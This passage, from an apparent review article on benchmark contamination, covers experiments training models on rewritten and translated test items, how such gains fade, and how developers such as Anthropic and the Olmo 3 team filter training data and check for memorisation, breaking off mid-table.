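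A developer can instead keep the questions the same and change the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) compared models from a late stage of pretraining with and without the data that the developers' filter had flagged. Removing this data changed scores substantially on DROP, SQuAD and the Minerva math problems. The filter had detected a complete leak of GSM8K, yet the model trained without the leaked data did better on it. The paper cites another team's explanation that the leaked questions were in a different format from the test. This comparison is much stronger than a split because both models answer the same questions. It still measures only the effect of the text that the filter found, since both models trained on any duplicates it missed.

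## Training experiments with paraphrased and translated test items

To measure the effect of duplicates that the matching rule missed, researchers deliberately add duplicates to the training data and compare the resulting model with one trained without them. Comparing flagged items with clean ones cannot reveal this effect.

These experiments all show that training on rewritten and translated test items can raise scores. The size of the increase varied, partly because the experiments used very different amounts of these items in training. Only some of the experiments tested the model on items that had no duplicate in the training data.

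### Heavy doses of rewritten questions

In 2023, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 and CodeLlama models on rewrites of entire test sets, then tested them on the original questions. In the table, "translations" are into Chinese for MMLU and into C for HumanEval.

| Benchmark | Model | Before | Trained on rewrites | Trained on translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 82.0 | 74.3 |
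| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 | Not tested |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 | Not tested |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9 | 67.7 | 45.7 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 |

The larger CodeLlama model scored above GPT-4's 67.0 on HumanEval, although n-gram matching would not have flagged any of the CodeLlama model's training data.

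The MMLU figures are for versions with both the question and the answer options reworded. Scores were even higher when the options kept their original wording. With questions translated into Chinese, the 13B model scored 93.7 instead of 80.9, so part of that gain probably came from recognising the text of the correct option.

The models trained on rewritten test items far more intensively than is likely to happen by accident. For MMLU, they made 16 passes over the rewritten test set and trained on nothing else. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the original models had five worked examples in the prompt and the trained models had none, but that difference is unlikely to explain gains of 30 points or more. A bigger problem is that every test question had a rewrite in the training data, so the scores can't be used to tell whether the models recalled the answers or became better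 at the task.

### Verbatim copies in small models

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on data containing up to 3,162 exact copies of the MATH test set. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored close to a model trained without any copies. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum.

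Schaeffer and colleagues then tested two altered versions of the problems, one reworded with the same numbers and the other with the same wording but different numbers. Scores on both versions were at most 0.04%, or two problems in 5,000, with up to 316 copies of the original test in the training data. The researchers conclude that the gains on the original test came from verbatim memorisation.

This is compatible with the 2023 results, since those models were trained on rewrites and tested on the original items, while these were trained on the originals and tested on rewrites. Ability also matters, because without contamination the small models solved almost no MATH problems and so had little skill to apply to reworded ones. Llama 2 13B, by contrast, could already solve 28.7% of GSM8K.

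A model is also more likely to depart from a memorised solution when the solution is long. If it stays on the memorised text with probability p at each token, it completes a solution of L tokens with probability pᴸ. For p = 0.99, that is 37% for 100 tokens and 2% for 400. Schaeffer and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they raised the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, from 0 to 1. In the largest model with 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on those of 400.

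Multiple-choice tests lack this protection because the model only has to rank the right option highest. Bordt and colleagues took some of the questions from a mix of such tests and put four copies of each into the training data of a 124-million-parameter model. The model answered 48.1% of the copied questions correctly, compared with 42.2% of the rest.

### Training on half of a benchmark

To separate recall from improvement at the task, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in two. They trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on duplicates of the items in one half, the "seen" half, and tested it on the original items in both halves. As a control, they also tested it on a related benchmark, using TrueDetective (detective stories) for MuSR, HumanEval for MBPP and ARC-Challenge (science questions) for ZebraLogic. If scores rise on the unseen half but not on the control, they call the gain shallow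 generalisation.

MuSR's murder mysteries were the easiest to vary. Each begins as a tree of facts about two suspects, which a language model turns into a long story. The researchers generated new stories from the same tree, or from a tree with some or all of the facts about the innocent suspect changed, and kept the murderer the same. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 paraphrased each task and wrote alternative Python solutions. For ZebraLogic, the researchers paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues and swapped categories, for example replacing colours with shapes.

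The table gives accuracy in percent. "Similar texts" are the non-duplicate passages in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data whose embeddings were closest to the benchmark items. Rows without duplicates have no seen half.

| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | New story, same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
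| MuSR | New story, innocent suspect's facts all changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MuSR | Similar texts | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Rewrites | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
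| ZebraLogic | Shuffled, swapped and paraphrased | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar texts | – | 22.9 | Not tested |

Training on each kind of duplicate raised accuracy on MuSR by about 20 points, equally on the seen and unseen halves. Memorised answers would have helped only on the seen half, so the model must have learned something that applies to MuSR mysteries in general. Accuracy on the control, TrueDetective, stayed flat, but this is weak evidence that the improvement was limited to MuSR. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, and Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that a test this hard might not show a real improvement in reasoning.

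Some of the gain also depended on the quality of the worked answers. Olmo 3 Instruct is not a reasoning model, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5, which solves 91.6% of the mysteries, write the reasoning for each training item. In a shorter run with GPT-4.1 mini as the teacher, the trained model scored 81 to 83% instead of 86 to 87%. A duplicate on a web page seldom comes with a step-by-step solution from a much stronger model.

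The meaning of the gain on the unseen half is open to dispute. The training stories duplicate nothing in that half. Relative to those items, the stories are just other puzzles from the same generator, and training on newly generated mysteries with no counterpart in the benchmark might have raised the score as much. The researchers report no such run. Palavalli and colleagues would call practice on puzzles of the same kind ordinary preparation. But if the skill doesn't extend beyond MuSR, a reader who takes the score as a measure of general reasoning will still be misled.

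Training on the similar texts cannot show whether practice on the same type of puzzle would raise the score, because none of the texts for MuSR posed a problem like MuSR's. It shows only that fine-tuning alone is not enough to raise the score. For ZebraLogic, most of the closest texts were much easier riddles, and training on them reduced accuracy by 14 points.

The MBPP results don't fit the pattern of shallow generalisation. Training on exact copies mostly helped on the seen half, as memorisation would. Training on rewrites raised scores on both halves by 7 to 9 points and on HumanEval, the control, by nearly 12. The researchers call this surprising. The rewrites may have taught the model to write better Python, since the instructions asked for several structurally different solutions to each task, with a comment above every line of code. Some of the 7-point rise on the unseen half could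 also be chance, because each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Olmo 3 had already trained on semantic duplicates of every MBPP item, so the experiment measures only the effect of more exposure.

Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles had almost no effect, and training on puzzles with all three changes reduced accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves of the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that combining the changes made both the puzzles and the teacher's reasoning too different from the test. The half meant to be unseen was also contaminated, because Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of about half of the benchmark.

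In these experiments, a duplicate's textual similarity to the test item was a poor predictor of its effect on the score, so a detector that ranks duplicates by similarity would not have ranked them by effect. The most heavily altered mysteries raised scores as much as exact copies did, while logic puzzles with the same clues in different words had almost no effect.

### A dose closer to real data

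Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item, because they estimated that duplicates make up 40% of the 0.1% of examples most similar to it. They based a second experiment on this rate.

They then applied that rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data with rewritten mysteries, four for each of the 125 items in the seen half. Another run used 500 exact copies instead, and a clean run used neither. They trained three base models for ten epochs (passes through the data), with settings close to those Olmo 3's developers used. The table shows accuracy on the unseen half.

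| Model | Before | Clean, epoch 5 | Rewrites, epoch 5 | Clean, epoch 10 | Rewrites, epoch 10 | Exact copies, epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 56.4 | 69.0 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

After ten epochs, the models trained on rewrites scored 10 to 11 points higher than the clean models on mysteries that had no duplicate in the training data. All three differences were statistically significant.

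The Olmo 3 result is the least convincing. The two runs were indistinguishable at epoch 5, but the clean run then lost 6.4 points while the other gained 5.9, so more than half of the final 11.4-point gap came from the clean run's decline. The p-value for this gap (0.037) reflects variation between mysteries, not between repeated training runs, and the clean run's 6-point drop over five epochs suggests that results also vary considerably between training runs. The Qwen models are better evidence because the gap opened even though their clean runs improved.

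All three models started close to 50%, the score expected from guessing between two suspects, so they may have learned how to approach this kind of puzzle from the rewritten mysteries. On the TrueDetective control, Olmo 3 stayed near chance but Qwen3 improved modestly, so Qwen3's gain may not have been entirely shallow.

The experiment may have used more duplicates than ordinary training data contains. Its duplicate rate comes from MBPP, whose short, elementary tasks recur constantly in code and tutorials. The search found no duplicates of MuSR, so MuSR's natural rate is unknown and could be zero. The same calculation for CodeForces, where about 0.5% of candidates were duplicates, gives roughly 5 in a million, about 80 times lower than the rate used. The total number of duplicates was also high because all 125 items had them at once. Murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set, and over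 ten epochs the model saw versions of each item 40 times.

A larger dataset would have the opposite effect, because at the same rate a model could encounter more versions of each item in a single pass. The experiment shows how a rate like MBPP's can affect a different kind of benchmark, but not how often that rate occurs.

Gains on unseen items also distort the comparison of flagged and clean items, and the error can be large. After ten epochs with rewrites, Qwen3 8B scored 73.6% on the seen half and 68.9% on the unseen half, or 71.25% overall. The clean model scored 60.4% and 59.0% on the same halves, or 59.7% overall, so the actual gain was about 11.6 points. A perfect detector would flag the seen half, and subtracting the unseen-half score from the overall score would give an estimated gain of only about 2.4 points, because training raised the score on the unseen half too.

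Exact copies would be much easier to notice by comparing scores on the seen and unseen halves. After training on exact copies of the seen half, Qwen3 8B scored 99.2% on it, 34 points more than on the unseen half.

### Translated test items

Many builders create benchmarks in other languages by translating English ones, so translated test items are plentiful. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 242 datasets from 51 multilingual benchmarks. It counted each language in each dataset separately and found that 56% of the material was translated from English.

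*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (Yao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such translations raise scores on the English original. The researchers translated three multiple-choice benchmarks into seven languages with Llama 3 8B, then trained two models on the translations, one benchmark and one language at a time. Training ran for 36 epochs, even more than in the 2023 paraphrase experiment. All scores in the table are for the English test.

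| Model | Benchmark | Clean model | Trained on English copies | Lowest score after a translation | Highest score after a translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MMLU | 63.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 (German) | 80.6 (Spanish) |
| Llama 3 8B | ARC-Challenge | 60.8 | 91.6 | 46.2 (Korean) | 79.9 (Italian) |
| Llama 3 8B | MathQA | 42.0 | 97.8 | 81.7 (Korean) | 95.1 (French) |
| Qwen1.5 7B | MMLU | 60.1 | 97.9 | 62.0 (Korean) | 77.5 (Spanish) |
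| Qwen1.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 64.2 | 97.0 | 52.6 (Korean) | 84.0 (Chinese) |
| Qwen1.5 7B | MathQA | 39.0 | 95.6 | 77.0 (Japanese) | 90.4 (French) |

Scores rose most on MathQA, by at least 38 points in every language. Most of its answer options are numbers, which look the same in every language, so translation hides very little of the answer. MMLU scores rose by 1 to 17 points. On ARC-Challenge, half of the 14 combinations of model and language scored below the clean model. Yao and colleagues suggest poor translations as a cause.

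European languages usually transferred better to English than Asian languages did, perhaps because they share more word fragments with English. An exception was Qwen1.5, whose best result on ARC-Challenge came from Chinese.

Less training on test items produced smaller gains. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four models on English training questions plus Arabic translations of 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test items. The table gives the models' accuracy on the English MMLU.

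| Model | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 28.4 |

Every score rose with exposure, but some of the rise may have had nothing to do with leaked answers. The Arabic items were added to the English data, so models with more exposure also trained for longer, and the researchers held out no test items at full exposure. Llama's overall score rose by 4.9 points at 10% exposure, which seems too much to come from the leaked items alone. If only those items had improved, accuracy on them would have had to rise by 49 points, from about 33% to 82%. Leaking another 40% of the test then added just 0.8 points. Extra practice in answering multiple-choice questions could explain much of the initial rise. Mistral's gain looks more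 like an effect of the leaked items, since most of it came at the highest exposure levels. Gemma's score only moved from slightly below the 25% expected from guessing to slightly above it.

On XQuAD, a reading comprehension test, three of the models ended with higher scores, but Mistral's score fell from 30.2 to 11.4 at full exposure. XQuAD supplies the passage that contains the answer, so earlier exposure to the question should matter less.

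### Behavioural checks for translated exposure

Both teams propose checks that need only the model and the benchmark. Yao and colleagues replace the wrong options in each question with the right answers to other questions. This makes the test easier for a model that understands the question, because most of the new options are unrelated to it. A model that memorised the answers has learned every option as a correct one, so memorisation no longer helps it choose. When MMLU was altered this way, the clean Llama 3's score rose from 63.8% to 90.1%, while the score of the model trained on French translations fell from 79.2% to 36.5%.

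The check worked well after 36 epochs of training, but lighter exposure may not cause this confusion. The check also works only on models that can do the test. Yao and colleagues flagged Microsoft's Phi-2 as possibly contaminated on MMLU because its score rose by only 1.2 points. But its original score was 23.8%, about what guessing gives with four options, and a model that is guessing gains nothing from easier options.

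Abbas and colleagues ask the same question in English, Arabic and French with shuffled options and count how often all three answers agree. Independent guesses among four options would all agree about 6% of the time (1/16). Agreement rose with exposure in all four models, though not steadily.

However, high agreement can have other causes. At full exposure, Gemma gave the same answer in all three languages 85% of the time, but its English accuracy was 28%, so most of its matching answers were wrong. A preference for one answer letter could cause this. Mistral had the largest gain in accuracy, yet its agreement rose only from 24% to 31%. The researchers present the measure as a diagnostic that can't prove a model trained on the test.

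### Questions without answers

In a machine translation test, the source sentence is the question and the reference translation is the answer, so researchers can leak each separately to study which part must leak to affect scores. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) compared leaking only the source, only the translation, and both together.

The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They first ran an 8-gram search, found that about 10% of the test examples were already in the training data, and removed those from the test. They then resumed training from earlier checkpoints of the clean models, mixing in 1, 10 or 100 copies of each remaining example. These leaked examples came from the 2023 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition, and they used the 2024 edition as a clean test.

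The researchers measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the n-grams that a translation shares with the reference. Leaking both sides raised BLEU by up to 30 points in the larger model and about 9 in the smaller one. Scores rose by up to 26 points more on the leaked test than on the clean test, so most of the gain did not carry over to new sentences. On MuSR, by contrast, the two halves gained equally.

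Leaking only one side of the translation pairs had small and inconsistent effects, and scores on the leaked and clean tests changed by about the same amount. Researchers dispute whether a question without its answer counts as contamination. For translation at these model sizes, a leaked question made the score misleading only if its answer leaked too. This may not hold for questions whose answers a model can learn elsewhere.

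Kocyigit and colleagues also found no measurable effect in languages that were almost absent from the training data. A duplicate translated into a language the model has never learned is therefore probably harmless.

### When exposure fades

The fine-tuning experiments tested models immediately after exposure. A test item that leaks into pretraining data may appear long before training ends, and the model can later lose what it gained from that item. Bordt and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of this forgetting, using exact copies of multiple-choice questions.

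The Chinchilla rule recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that training length, four copies of each question gave a 1.6-billion-parameter model an advantage of 16 points on the copied questions. Longer training shrank such advantages. With 12 copies spread through the data, a 124-million-parameter model had an advantage of 18 points at twice the Chinchilla length and no measurable advantage at 15 times that length. In another run, the researchers inserted the copies early and then trained on clean text for five more Chinchilla lengths, after which the model had no advantage even on questions copied 144 times.

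A test on OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the developers of Olmo 3, gave similar results. Training on four copies of each of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The effect was no longer significant on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy, while about 2 points of the gain remained on HellaSwag and PIQA.

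Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine step in training that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each update. With learning rate γ and decay parameter λ, each step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − γλ. What an update at step t₁ added to the weights has therefore shrunk by step t₂ to a fraction

w = (1 − γλ)^(t₂ − t₁)

of its original size, if the learning rate is constant. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, half is left after about 23,000 steps and 1% after about 154,000. Forgetting in the experiments was faster than this. From published training settings, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They could not test the larger model directly, and early data can still have an indirect influence through the updates that followed.

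A model needs new training text to fully forget test items it has seen. When Bordt and colleagues continued training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the model's advantage on those items levelled off above zero. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset for several epochs, and little or no training follows it. Contamination at that stage, like the ZebraLogic copies in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, is therefore much less likely to fade.

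The effect of leaked translations also depends on when they appear in pretraining. In one run by Kocyigit and colleagues, an early burst raised scores by about 70 BLEU points, but the gain shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. Late exposure produced a smaller initial gain but a larger final effect, and copies spread evenly through training had the largest final effect. Bordt and colleagues also found that spaced repetition had the strongest lasting effect. Even spacing is the most realistic case, because developers normally shuffle their data.

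Later fine-tuning can even reverse the benefit of contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their contaminated models on the MATH training set and measured the loss, or prediction error, on the test solutions. The loss fell for models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test and rose for those trained on more. On problems with new numbers, fine-tuning reduced the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. The models improved at mathematics while losing the memorised solutions, and in these small models the second effect was larger.

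None of the forgetting experiments used paraphrases or translations. A model might forget a general method learned from many varied examples more slowly than the wording of one question, or later training might reinforce the method. The experiments also held the number of copies fixed, so the copies became a smaller share of the data as more text was added. This is a fair model of a benchmark file that leaked once, but it fits texts like the sphere-volume function from the previous searches poorly, because people keep writing them. If 4 in 10,000 new examples duplicate an MBPP item, a developer who trains on ten times as much data also trains on ten times as many duplicates, and the model gets no long stretch of clean text in which to forget them.

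## What developers disclose, and what got past their filters

Readers who cannot search a model's training data depend on what its developer reports about filtering. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the filtering procedures described in nine model reports. The table covers seven of those reports, roughly in order of release.

| Model | Method disclosed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Matching 50-character strings |
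| Llama 3 (2024) | Exact matching |
| Qwen2.5-Math (2024) | 13-grams |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 10-grams |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | N-grams of unstated length, and a semantic method |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 13-grams, with later steps that run only on matches |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Exact matching, substrings and 20-grams |

Every method these developers name compares wording. Google mentions a semantic method for Gemini 2.5 but does not name or describe it, so readers cannot tell whether it would find a paraphrase. In Olmo 3's procedure, a paraphrase that shares no 13-gram with the test item never reaches the later steps.

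Readers need to know which datasets and benchmarks a developer checked, as well as the method it used. Olmo 3's 13-gram search should have caught the verbatim ZebraLogic copies in the model's reinforcement-learning data. Perhaps the developers didn't run the search on that dataset, or didn't include that benchmark when they did. Spiesberger and colleagues report that the developers have since fixed the error.

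The survey's entry for Claude Opus 4.5 agrees with Anthropic's own account but omits one of the three filters and all the thresholds. The survey includes no reports from 2026. Spiesberger and colleagues explain that newer releases omit the procedure or refer to an older document. Some other developers now disclose more. NVIDIA, for example, published its filters' recall on altered test items.

### The filters for Claude Opus 4.5

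A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, abilities and risks. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company describes three filters:

1. **Exact matches.** Anthropic searched the training data for exact copies of test material and removed documents with five or more matching question-answer pairs. This filter is meant for multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and GPQA.
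2. **Approximate matches.** For longer test items, Anthropic listed every run of 20 consecutive tokens in the training documents and the evaluations. It dropped documents whose 20-grams overlapped with any evaluation by more than 40%.
3. **Canary strings.** Some benchmarks contain a distinctive string of characters that marks the text as test material. Anthropic dropped documents that contained one of two well-known strings, and in some cases dropped associated documents too.

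The first filter removes pages that reproduce a large part of a benchmark, but it keeps a forum post about a single question. Fifty pages with up to four questions each could contain all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with answers, without any page reaching the five-question limit.

Anthropic does not say whether the second filter measures overlap as a share of the question's 20-grams or the page's, and this affects how strict the filter is. Suppose a 2,000-token web page quotes a 100-token question verbatim. The question contains 81 20-grams and the page contains 1,981, so the overlap is 100% of the question but only 4% of the page. The filter would remove the page under the first measure and keep it under the second. Even under the first measure, changing three well-spaced tokens in the question would reduce the overlap to 26%, below the limit.

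After filtering, Anthropic staff searched the training data by hand for descriptions, questions and answers from the benchmarks, using fragments and rearrangements of that text. They found low contamination for many of the benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. The card gives no figures for this check. The check also relied on matching text, so it would have had trouble finding thoroughly reworded material.

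### The AIME answers that survived

The filters failed on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes answered an AIME question correctly even though its reasoning did not lead to that answer.

In the published example, the task is to find the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 is not empty and has a least common multiple of 2025, write this as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and give m + n. The model correctly counted 27,904 suitable subsets out of 32,768, but then subtracted one for the empty set, which the count had already excluded, and got 27,903/32,768. The numerator and denominator add up to 60,671, but the model answered 237.

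Without the mistaken subtraction, the fraction is 27,904/32,768, which reduces to 109/128, so the correct answer is 109 + 128 = 237. The model could conceivably have corrected its mistake without writing the correction down, so the transcript alone does not prove memorisation. But Anthropic then investigated the training data and found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-generated answers that targeted attempts at removal had missed.

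None of the three filters suits this material. A page about one problem cannot contain five question-answer pairs, a reworded question may share no 20-gram with the original, and there is no reason to expect a canary string in text copied from a school competition.

Anthropic also blames formatting differences. The card prints the question in LaTeX, a typesetting language that puts a dollar sign on each side of a formula. The question's longest stretch without a formula is 16 words. If a web page omits the dollar signs and the filter does not remove them from the original, the two versions probably share no run of 20 tokens, although a reader would consider them identical.

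The account of the filters shows that the developer's own procedure missed reworded test items in a real training run, but it does not say how many AIME questions were affected or how many points those questions added to the score. In outside work, Spiesberger and colleagues re-ran the Opus 4.5 filters on duplicates they had confirmed, and the filters removed less than 1% of them.

### Canary strings

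A canary string is a long, arbitrary sequence of characters that would almost never occur by chance. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022, introduced canary strings to benchmarks. The string appears in every file of the benchmark, and developers delete any training document that contains it. The search takes little compute and catches text containing the string regardless of wording or language, including discussions of a test that do not quote the questions.

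Filtering by canary string works only if everyone who copies the material also copies the string. Someone who paraphrases a question, translates it, or posts a solution on a homework site has no reason to keep the string, and a plagiarist can delete it. Text without the string passes the filter. Zhang and colleagues add that benchmark authors use canaries inconsistently and that many test items come from older sources that never had one.

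Anthropic recommends that benchmark authors add canaries to future evaluations, and that people who run the evaluations add canaries to the models' responses. The second recommendation addresses the model-generated AIME answers, but it would require everyone who publishes such responses to cooperate, and it doesn't help with copies already online.

Canaries can also serve as a test, because a model that can complete the string has almost certainly trained on text that contained it. Users have reported such completions from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The Claude Opus 4.5 case is puzzling because Anthropic says it filtered on the BIG-bench canary, and nobody outside the company knows how the string got through.

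A model reproducing a canary string is weak evidence that a particular score is contaminated. Blog posts and papers quote the BIG-bench string without any test questions, and later benchmarks reused it or built their own strings around it, so completing it doesn't show which benchmark leaked, if any did. Failing to complete it is no more informative, because the questions could have leaked without the string.

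Developers also disagree about whether to use canaries. According to a Google employee, Google removes text containing benchmark questions from Gemini's training data, whether or not the text has a canary, and does not filter on canaries themselves. This catches copies of questions that lack a canary, but it can miss documents that have one and discuss a test without quoting it. Anthropic used both methods.

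### Checks on the model's own output

In 2026 Anthropic began publishing checks that do not depend on finding a match in the training data. The most detailed are in the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, where Anthropic examines several benchmarks whose material is hard to keep out of the training data.

SWE-bench asks a model to fix real problems in open-source software, and the official fixes are public. Anthropic filtered the training data but still found signs of memorisation in all three versions of the benchmark it checked. In one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the official fix and reproduced its helper functions exactly.

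To estimate the effect, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each proposed fix with the official one and give a probability that the proposed fix was memorised. Distinctive comments counted as evidence, as did copied code if the problem could have been solved in other ways. Anthropic told the model to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate program looked for long comments copied word for word. If either check flagged any attempt by any of the models, Anthropic marked the whole problem as possibly memorised.

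| SWE-bench version | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points |
| Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points |
| Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points |

At a threshold of 0.7, the checks removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each version, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview also stayed ahead at every other threshold. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement, and cites similar gains on internal tests that are not in any training data.

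This is good evidence that copying official fixes does not explain most of the lead. It is weaker evidence about semantic duplicates, because a model that learned a fix from a tutorial or discussion might write it differently and get a low probability of memorisation. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder problems. Its pass rate stayed roughly level when flagged problems were put back in the test, while the older models' rates fell. The card gives no error rate for the Claude model that judged the fixes.

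For CharXiv, a test of reading charts from scientific papers, Anthropic removed training samples whose images matched the test images. It found the matches by comparing perceptual hashes, short codes that stay nearly the same when an image is resized or compressed. A text search then showed that most of the question-answer pairs were still in the training data.

Anthropic therefore rewrote 100 items by hand so that the answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, it might change a question about the second-highest line in a chart to one about the second-lowest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. If the models had relied on memorised answers, they should have scored lower on the rewritten items.

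The comparison makes it unlikely that memorised answers raised the score much. It could miss a small benefit, because a score of about 86% on 100 items has a standard error of about 3.5 points and the new questions may have been slightly easier. Like the paraphrase tests described earlier, it also cannot detect a benefit that applies to both versions, such as familiarity with the same chart or this type of question.

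Anthropic left MMMU-Pro, a test built from university exams and textbooks, out of the card. Many of its images were in the training data, and few of its questions could be rewritten without changing their difficulty.

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. To see how many answers a model already knew, Anthropic ran it without web access or extended reasoning, and it answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. Some of those responses contained long chains of deduction. Among responses of at most 5,000 tokens, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation. This limit is rough because the figure may include facts the model knew without having seen the question. It may also miss leaked answers that the model needed a longer response to recall.

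A model with web access can also look up answers during the test, which no training filter can prevent. When models take Humanity's Last Exam with search tools, Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the exam and has another Claude model read the transcripts. Anthropic counts any answer that came from such a site as wrong.

### What later system cards kept

Checks on a model's output have to be repeated for every new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, and the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both refer readers to the Mythos Preview card for SWE-bench memorisation screening. The published screening results are for fixes written by earlier models, so they cannot show what the newer ones memorised. The SWE-bench section of Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 does not mention the screening.

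The description of SWE-bench Pro's official fixes also changed, from "no" public leakage in the April and May cards to "reduced" leakage in the June and July cards. The newer wording is more accurate, since Anthropic had already reported signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro in April.

The later cards rely more on tests that are too new to have leaked into the training data. Claude Opus 5's training data ends in May 2026, so Anthropic tested it on the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and on 49 research-level problems released in June. For Opus 4.8, it used the March 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and said it was confident there was no contamination, although it says only that "almost all" of the training data predates the competition.

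New questions are the best protection against copies and rewrites of test items, but they don't rule out older problems that use the same method. New tests are also often small. Opus 5 scored 90.8% on the 49 problems without tools, with a standard error of about 4 points. Zhang and colleagues add that continually changing a test's questions makes progress hard to track over time, and that each new set loses its advantage once later models train on more recent data.

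### The case for publishing overlap figures

Zhang and colleagues argue that any developer that publishes a score on a public benchmark should also publish the training data or a measure of its overlap with that benchmark. They compare this to the confidence intervals that statisticians report with their estimates. The developer would choose how to measure the overlap, since it also chooses which benchmarks to report.

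"Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap" examines the leading models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Nine developers met the paper's standard for disclosure, four because their training data was open and five because they described overlap or filtering clearly enough. Three more provided information when the researchers contacted them.

Zhang and colleagues give GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI reported strong results on CodeForces problems and said there was no contamination. An outside user then found that the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems he tried and none of the more recent ones. Zhang and colleagues believe that published overlap figures would have revealed the contamination from the start. They are probably right if the training data contained the old problems verbatim, but if the model had learned from paraphrases, the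 measured n-gram overlap could have been low.

Their standard has the same weakness. It does not assess the quality of a developer's method, and it counts filtering the training data in advance as reporting zero overlap. Apple met the standard this way. The developer of Claude Opus 4.5 also filtered in advance but still found reworded test items, so a reported zero would have been wrong for that model.

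Zhang and colleagues accept that current methods of measuring overlap are limited. They want private tests, new tests, canaries and tests of the model's behaviour to continue alongside the published figures, so outsiders can compare the results. If a developer reports no overlap but its model does much worse on new questions of similar difficulty, readers have reason to doubt the report.

### What a useful disclosure contains

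Readers need more than a method's name to judge a filter. The table lists the most important details and compares them with the account of the Claude Opus 4.5 filters, which is more detailed than most.

| Detail | Why it matters | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
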